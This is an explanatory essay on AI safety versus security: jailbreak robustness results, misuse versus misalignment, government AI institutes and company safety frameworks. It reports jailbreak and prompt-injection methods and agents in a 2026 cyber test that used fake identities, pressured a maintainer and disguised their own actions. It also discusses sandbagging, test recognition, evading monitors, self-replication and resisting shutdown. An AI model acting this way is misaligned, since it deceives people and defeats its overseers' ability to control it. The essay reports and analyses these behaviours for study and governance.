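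Carlini gave alignment researchers another reason to care about attackers. He argued that if a skilled person can't make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This is a good argument about random failures, but it is weaker for a model that looks for ways around its restrictions, because such a model might be better at finding them than its tester.

### Where the safeguards stand in 2026

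Most companies no longer rely on refusal training alone. They also monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and they fix newly discovered jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A jailbreak that works for a wide range of harmful requests is called universal.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of government testing. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but some had become much harder to find. It compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second.

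The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models remained especially easy to misuse because anyone can download and run them, cheaply remove their refusals, and switch off any monitoring.

The Institute also tested the old hope that models would resist attacks better as they became more capable. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most.

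FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 show how large these differences between companies had become. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-assembled jailbreaks in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

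| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The zeros are an achievement, given that three-quarters of the expert jailbreaks worked on Grok. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which worry security researchers most. They describe their test as a minimum standard that doesn't guarantee security. They also point out that if one model refuses to help, a terrorist can try another, so the two good results protect the public less than they would if every company matched them.

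*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), from a month earlier, is less reassuring about Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted even the most effective family of attacks 89% of the time, but the study concludes that the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", and that successful attacks usually worked within one or two steps. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can give many harmful answers even if no single jailbreak works across a whole area.

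The red-team study also found that a new version of a model can be weaker than the last in some areas. Timm and colleagues saw the same thing with Grok. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. A company therefore has to repeat the tests for every release.

Complicated jailbreaks used to make models noticeably worse at their work, so attackers often got bad answers, but this protection has mostly disappeared. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in performance at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five standard tests. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The strongest known attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems evaded them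 almost completely and barely reduced the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

Imperfect safeguards can still be worth having. The UK AI Security Institute thinks they can delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available and easy to use, which gives defenders time to prepare. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get past is a small obstacle for a government, but it would stop many amateurs.

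### Two words, or one?

In 2024, after the first wave of jailbreaks, Qi and colleagues argued that anyone managing AI risk has to plan for both accidents and attackers, and that each field's vocabulary can mislead people in the other. A security researcher who breaks a chatbot's refusals may decide that the training is worthless, although it still prevents a good deal of harm among people who aren't trying to break it. Someone focused mainly on safety may see a high refusal rate and forget that a determined attacker won't behave like the people in the test.

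The researchers also replied to critics who thought jailbreaks were unimportant because the resulting bomb instructions were naive. To a security researcher, a safeguard has failed if an attacker can switch it off, whatever the model outputs afterwards, and a later model may produce better instructions. Anthropic's results two years later support their argument.

The confusion can affect laws. If academics campaign for rules on "AI safety" and assume the phrase includes attacks, officials who are used to separating safety from security may write rules that leave attacks out. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-made. These help honest people label their work, but a forger can often remove them, so a law that requires watermarks may prevent much less forgery than lawmakers expect.

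Planning for both is hard because the aims can conflict. Training a model to withstand attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. FAR.AI's 2023 article cites a defence for image classifiers that lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures of faces from 99.4% to 94%. Such a loss would not be worthwhile for a hospital whose model is never attacked.

Lin and colleagues agree that AI systems need both kinds of protection, but they object to using "AI safety" for both, as the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report did. They sort problems by intent, so they count jailbreaks as security problems even though jailbreaks defeat alignment training. They expect this distinction to help funders and regulators match each problem with people who have the right tools.

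Lin and colleagues' scheme doesn't deal well with criminals who don't need to break anything, such as a fraudster with an unrestricted model. They want security to protect an AI system's data, algorithms and operations. The fraudster attacks none of these, yet their examples for chatbots list intentional misuse under security. They also acknowledge that a safety flaw can cause a security breach, as when an attacker exploits a model that follows instructions too readily. A security team responsible for the breach would then need the safety team to repair the flaw.

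Qi and colleagues deal with such cases more easily because they can count one incident as both a security failure (the attack on the safeguard) and a safety failure (the injury that follows). Their approach seems better for a company deciding what could go wrong with a product. The stricter definitions are more useful for dividing a research budget, provided somebody checks for problems that neither half covers.

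### Is a failed refusal misuse or misalignment?

When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, a person intends the harm, so this is misuse. The developers didn't want the model to answer, so an ordinary jailbreak like this is also misalignment if disobeying the developers is enough, but not if misalignment requires that neither the developers nor the user intended the action.

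A company that sees the failure as misuse will try to make attacks take more time and money, and will measure success in hours or dollars per jailbreak. It will add monitoring, ban abusive accounts, offer rewards for reported jailbreaks and perhaps check who its customers are before it lets them ask about dangerous biology. The test results favour this approach, since the largest recent gains came after companies added layers of defence. But the underlying model may be no more trustworthy than before, which matters if the company also uses it as an agent where it isn't monitored.

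A company that sees the problem as misalignment will ask why a change of wording changed what the model did. It will look for better training methods, and it may hold back a model whose good behaviour is so fragile. When Christiano worried that the public would come to think of alignment as making chatbots inoffensive, Stephen Casper shared the worry but supported a connection like this, rejecting the idea that work on existential risk is separate from the uses of today's models. The drawback is that a company that released nothing until its models were robust might never release anything, since more than ten years of research on adversarial examples has not solved the problem.

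For agents, the answer is more clearly "both". Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants instructions in material that an honest user's AI system will read. Suppose a criminal sends the hospital an invoice containing a hidden order to copy the patient files, and the billing agent obeys. The criminal intends the harm, but neither the developer nor the billing manager intended the agent to copy the files. Banning the manager's account would make no sense, so the company has to train the agent to ignore orders from strangers. Because that training will sometimes fail, the company also has to limit where the agent can send files.

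Companies have a financial reason to blame a failed refusal on misuse by the user, since calling it misalignment comes close to admitting that their product is defective. Qi and colleagues note that under American law, a developer that used the best available safeguards might escape liability if a user deliberately got around them, because the user's act could break the chain of causation. The law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreement on what counts as reasonable protection against jailbreaks.

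## From the Bletchley summit to the UK AI Security Institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, hosted by Rishi Sunak's government. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants, including China and the United States, warned in a single sentence of both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

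The declaration's details lean toward misuse. The participants were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, where the usual threat is a person with bad intentions.

According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the talks covered misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, "rogue AI", and AI's effects on society. On rogue AI, the delegates judged current systems "relatively easily controlled" and resolved to list decisions that nobody should hand to an AI system. They treated loss of control as a problem for later, much as Obama's advisers had in 2016.

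The guest list also affected what people said about misuse. In Washington, discussions of AI and hacking were largely about China. At Bletchley, with Chinese officials present, people seem to have discussed only criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. CSIS thought this understandable, since Britain had gone to some trouble to invite China, but the discussion left out much of what the security community works on.

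Most of the civil-society groups that came to London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead. Many of them thought that focusing on the most advanced models distracted from bias, job losses and automated decisions that were already hurting people, and some thought powerful companies had taken over the subject. Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder version of the argument at the US embassy, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

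The complaint that the summit favoured long-term risks was only partly fair. Fraud and hacking were current problems, and the delegates also discussed discrimination. But in the chair's statement, the UK government listed misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability, but not bias, as the concerns participants found "particularly pressing".

### The American definition of a dual-use model

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an order on AI that combined the same two worries in a legal definition. Under *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), a "dual-use foundation model" was a large, general-purpose model that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

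- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about the models' training, the security of their weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on a more exact rule, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but there was no lower threshold for models that might be good at deceiving people.

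The definition covered what a model could do, regardless of its safeguards. In annotations published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained that this was because someone could train away a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. The definition also let officials avoid the question of motive. A model might evade oversight because a criminal told it to or because evasion helped it finish a task, and the company had to report it either way. This was a practical way to cover both misuse and misalignment in one rule. However, testing what a model can do doesn't show whether it is inclined to deceive anyone, which is what alignment researchers most want to know.

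The reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The Institute's first remit

At the summit, Sunak's government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which it had started that April with £100 million, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair. The Institute's advisers, carried over from the Taskforce, included Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, and Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. David Krueger had helped plan its research. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later became the Institute's chief scientist. From the beginning, it employed or consulted people from both communities.

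*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) sets out four subjects for testing: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or biological weapons; the effects of AI on society, including bias and discrimination; how well safeguards withstand attack; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as an AI system deceiving its operators or copying itself. The Institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

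In this founding paper, "AI safety" covered harm that was "deliberate or accidental", while "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems from attackers. A study of whether a chatbot helps poisoners therefore counted as safety work.

Some of the early tests measured "human uplift". The AI Safety Institute described them in February 2024 as comparing what bad actors could do with an AI system to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. Suppose 10 of 50 untrained people correctly plan a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 of another 50 do so with a chatbot. The chatbot has raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. That increase matters more than the 30% rate itself because criminals already have search engines.

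Other tests measured how well AI agents could plan and act with little supervision. These were useful for studying both misuse and misalignment, since a criminal could use an agent that hacks well, and such an agent would also do more damage if it were misaligned. In the first results, published in May 2024, agents could complete short software tasks but failed at longer ones, so loss of control still seemed some way off.

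### "Safety" becomes "security"

A Labour government replaced Sunak's in the summer of 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the Institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

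The Institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle pointed out that other parts of his department dealt with discrimination. Hogarth said the Institute's focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle said its work would not change. However, bias had been part of one of its four subjects in 2023.

Politics probably influenced the choice of word. Three days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new administration was about to cut staff at the American institute, whose employees had not been invited to Paris. A British minister who wanted to keep a similar institute had good reason to drop "safety" from its name.

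Critics disagreed about what had changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a "significant departure" from the original mandate. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that the Institute would examine military uses of AI, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry, but the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day of the renaming.

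The announcement did not mention loss of control, so anyone who read only that could reasonably conclude that the government had turned from misalignment to misuse. But Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account ten days later in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He cited Yoshua Bengio's warning that risks might come not just from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and said the Institute would be critical to dealing with these risks.

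### What the renamed Institute worked on

The Institute's later work still addressed misalignment. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and getting past identity checks. That December it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It had not seen models try to copy themselves unprompted, and it doubted they could succeed outside a test.

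In July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The Institute invited proposals from fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, which partly addressed the old complaint that alignment researchers talk only to each other. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the Institute had chosen about 60 projects. The fund is small compared with Coefficient Giving's commitments, but no government would have paid for this research in 2012.

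Security officials had also begun to talk about the problem. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, discussed autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should already be thinking deeply about this. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister told Parliament that the Institute's role was to gather evidence on how unintended behaviour might lead to loss of control.

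The Institute did more work on misuse as well, particularly on hacking. By 2026 it was reporting that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. In May 2026 it also published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. The topics it dropped in 2025 were mostly those of AI ethics.

### The cyber test of July 2026

Working on misuse and misalignment in the same institute did not guarantee that staff would consider both at once. In July 2026, the month of the break-in at Hugging Face, the Institute set AI agents a hacking challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network for such tests. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They wanted to know how much a skilled attacker could achieve with these models, so they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

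*Incident Report* (AI Security Institute, 2026) disclosed that agents in ten of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so these numbers don't allow a reliable comparison of the two models.

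That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

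On 28 July the Institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They shut the tests down within about an hour, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

Testing a model with open internet access and without filters makes sense if the danger is a criminal who may one day use it, because a more restricted test would underestimate what he could do. It is much riskier if the model itself may do something nobody wants. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as they improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction, and no system monitored the runs in real time. Although the institute had studied loss of control since 2023, it had set up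 a misuse test with too little thought for misalignment.

The agents' behaviour is hard to interpret. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. In other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge within that scope but went outside it anyway. The Institute could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional. Under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly, what the agent understood could decide whether this was misalignment or a mistake. Under the wide definition it was misalignment, since neither the developers nor the testers intended it.

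The Institute said it would analyse the case as both a cybersecurity and an alignment problem. It tightened network controls, added live monitoring, and began designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

### The American institute

The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in 2024 appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Daily Signal article, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as complaining at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but he still wanted the centre to ensure that commercial AI met national security standards. The UK and US governments thus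 dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other but kept national security as a reason for testing.

The American centre kept testing models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that May, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But a presidential order in June was narrower than Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 asks companies to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Officials use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is covered. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but bad at hacking would have counted as dual-use under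 Biden's definition, but would probably not be covered by the new order. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from safety, such as alignment with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from attack.

The administration has given some attention to control. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order requires AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

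The centre's public role has shrunk. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had not published it by September. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), found that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared this would politicize the findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money.

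| Late 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About eight times the American one | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, through agreements with five companies |
| Main work | Tests for misuse and loss of control, research on safeguards, grants for alignment | Tests of American and foreign models, mainly for national security |
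| Publication | Publishes research, including the report on its own July incident | Stopped publishing its model reviews |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs the parent institute |

### Three headings in the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Bengio to chair it and housed the secretariat in its new Institute. The 2026 edition divides risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime and fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI, and the report's examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Systemic risk in this sense differs somewhat from structural risk, which concerns the pressures on those who build and deploy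 AI.

The report's headings separate misuse from misalignment by cause, although the harm may be identical. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code in July, the software's users would have suffered a cyberattack, which the report discusses under malicious use. But nobody had acted maliciously, so the cause belonged under malfunctions. A reader who looked up only cyberattacks might never consider an agent that carries out an attack no person intended. Still, the report presents both subjects to the same officials, and a government that adopts its list has to decide who will handle each.

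### What the security label gained and put at risk

Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret. The founding paper gave this as a reason for having a state institute, and the head of GCHQ was an adviser before the Institute was renamed. The Institute therefore already had access to classified expertise, but the new name came with closer ties to the defence laboratory and the cyber agency. It may also have made loss of control a more respectable subject among security officials. McCallum could raise it in a speech about spies and terrorists, and refer to the Institute as a natural partner of MI5.

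The Institute also survived a change of governing party and kept a large budget, while its American counterpart lost staff, leaders and the right to publish. The word "security" can't fully explain the difference, because the Americans also justified their centre on national security grounds. British ministers had promised money for the rest of the decade and kept supporting the Institute after the politics of AI changed.

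The clearest loss was work on bias, which no longer had a place in the best-funded government institute of its kind. Secrecy is also a danger, because classified tests are hard for outsiders to check and officials can easily withhold results altogether, as the American centre shows. Britain's Institute has so far been more open, even about its own failure in July.

The label hasn't given the Institute any legal power over companies either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the Institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warns that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of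 catastrophe*.

At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

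## How AI companies' safety frameworks came to cover both risks

The British and American institutes can test new models only if companies cooperate, so the most detailed rules for dangerous models are those companies wrote for themselves. A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on the safeguards it requires when a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that succeeded Bletchley, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December of that year.

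### Threshold, test and safeguard

A company first names an ability that would make a model dangerous. It then tests new models for that ability and adds safeguards if a model has it or comes close. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind's researchers set the threshold by tracing the ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then looking for the lowest level of ability it would need to do so.

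Models improve between tests, so the alarm has to be set below the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that score is 60, and scores rise by at most 15 points between tests. An alarm at 45 is early enough, because a model that scores 44 today can reach at most 59 by the next test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for both kinds of risk:

| Step | Help with weapons | Undermining human control |
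|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |
| Test | How much does it help in specific attack scenarios, compared with having no generative AI? | Can it find out where it is running and get around basic oversight? |
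| Safeguard | Refusal training, monitoring, account bans, user checks and protection of the weights | Regular risk assessments, with monitoring of the model's reasoning where they show a need |

For biological weapons, testers can compare volunteers with and without access to the model, as the UK institute did in its uplift studies. If the model comes close to the threshold, staff strengthen the safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's managers must accept the safety case before release. Red teams also try to get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues recommend giving these testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they do.

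The misalignment threshold is harder to test, because a misaligned model that recognizes a test may behave well until it is over. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its developers' work, and a test catches 90% of such models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 1%. But if saboteurs recognize the test four times out of five and behave well when they do, the test catches only 18% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognizes it the same way each time.

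In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard for misaligned systems but will not guarantee it, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

Google's threshold avoids part of the problem because it depends only on what a model is able to do. A model that can't evade even basic oversight is a limited threat whatever its goals are. But a model could hide its abilities by doing badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would also make tests of whether a model could help someone build weapons unreliable, since a model that pretended to know little biology would get weaker safeguards than it needed. Tests for misuse therefore rely on the model trying its best, and whether it does is a question about alignment.

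The safeguards are easier to test. In a control evaluation, researchers tell a model to attempt sabotage and see whether their monitoring catches it. This doesn't show whether the model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

### Google DeepMind's framework from 2024 to 2026

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was almost entirely about misuse. It set thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented computers, a classic fear of the alignment community. Yet the company defined this area as "risks of the misuse" of such models, and explained the danger in terms of what might happen if bad actors had one. "Misaligned AI" appeared only in a list of possible additions to later versions.

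The people who developed the framework knew about misalignment. Rohin Shah helped develop it, and Allan Dafoe was one of the project's leaders. Dragan and colleagues wrote that it was meant to complement the company's alignment research. Google DeepMind had therefore divided the work internally. One group was trying to train trustworthy models, while the framework was for keeping dangerous models away from thieves and criminals. This division had a drawback, because alignment research, unlike the framework, set no point at which the company had to hold a model back. And if a model began copying itself unprompted, checks on its users would not help.

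Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, included an "exploratory" section on deceptive alignment, which the company defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. The section set two thresholds. A model at the first might be able to undermine human control if nobody monitored it, so the safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model at the second might be able to undermine control even when monitored. The company had no safeguard for the second threshold and was still researching the problem.

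The same version dropped the autonomy threshold because, according to a footnote, the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. In nine months, the framework had gone from treating a model's ability to spread by itself as a misuse problem to treating it mainly as a misalignment problem.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to models that might resist being shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

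In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework gave misalignment a regular place, in a joint section with automated AI research. But the company dropped the second of its two misalignment thresholds and moved the first, with nearly the same wording, to a new class for harm that is significant but not severe. Staff now add monitoring only if an assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable. However, these assessments must cover risky uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, whereas the company requires misuse safeguards only for outside release. This difference makes sense because outside criminals need access to a model to misuse it, while a misaligned model could do harm inside the company that built it.

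### Dividing risks by who has bad intent

The reasoning behind Google DeepMind's approach is clearest in the paper that Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, two months after version 2.0. To match risks with remedies, they sorted them by "which actor, if any, has bad intent" and not by the kind of harm, such as cyberattacks. They gave an example of each area:

- **Misuse:** a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.
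- **Misalignment:** a system gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper proposes remedies only for misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, has already made severe harm from human error very rare, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because reducing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

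"Bad intent" describes a misaligned AI system only loosely. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowingly causing harm even if it acts on an instinctive bias, or if training has taught it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good, so the "adversary" in a case of misalignment may mean well.

The paper also warns that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. In one example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. A filter for malicious requests might miss this because the person didn't start the plan, and a monitor for the system's attempts to copy itself might miss it because a human does the copying. But limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own, which the paper proposes as a measure against thieves, would hinder both the person and the system. The paper recommends using remedies for both misuse and misalignment in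 such cases and leaves open whether they need special ones.

Even here, the company handled the two risks differently. Shah and colleagues wrote that it puts its misuse strategy into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework, while its misalignment strategy begins with research on how to supervise AI systems well.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, touched on both risks. It set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached the third, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

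Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument about structural risk led the company to weaken a promise about misuse and misalignment. The argument has some merit, because one company's pause doesn't make another company's model safer. But any competitor could make the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would pause.

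The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, which the company still listed as current in December, has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to filter requests and answers, control access, reward people who report jailbreaks, and guard against theft. For misalignment, it instead promises to publish risk reports describing its models' abilities and inclinations and how they are monitored.

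Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows what such a description involves. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which the company has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one:

- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely".
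- The training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The company's alignment tests make it "unlikely".

No single piece of evidence is enough to justify the conclusion. Several weak pieces can be convincing together if they are independent, but a model that hid its aims might distort more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

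OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, rated models' risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI described autonomy first as an aid to large-scale misuse, but added that a model would need autonomy to escape or improve itself.

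In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework. It kept firm thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and dropped persuasion. It moved autonomy to a list of research topics without thresholds, which also included sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI still addressed misalignment by describing safeguards against a misaligned model next to those against malicious users, so a single threshold for hacking could lead to protection against both. This design is sensible given what happened in the UK institute's cyber test in July 2026.

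### The European code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter requires makers of the most advanced models to write a framework and assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document for companies, lists the same four risks. METR based its August 2025 edition mainly on the code.

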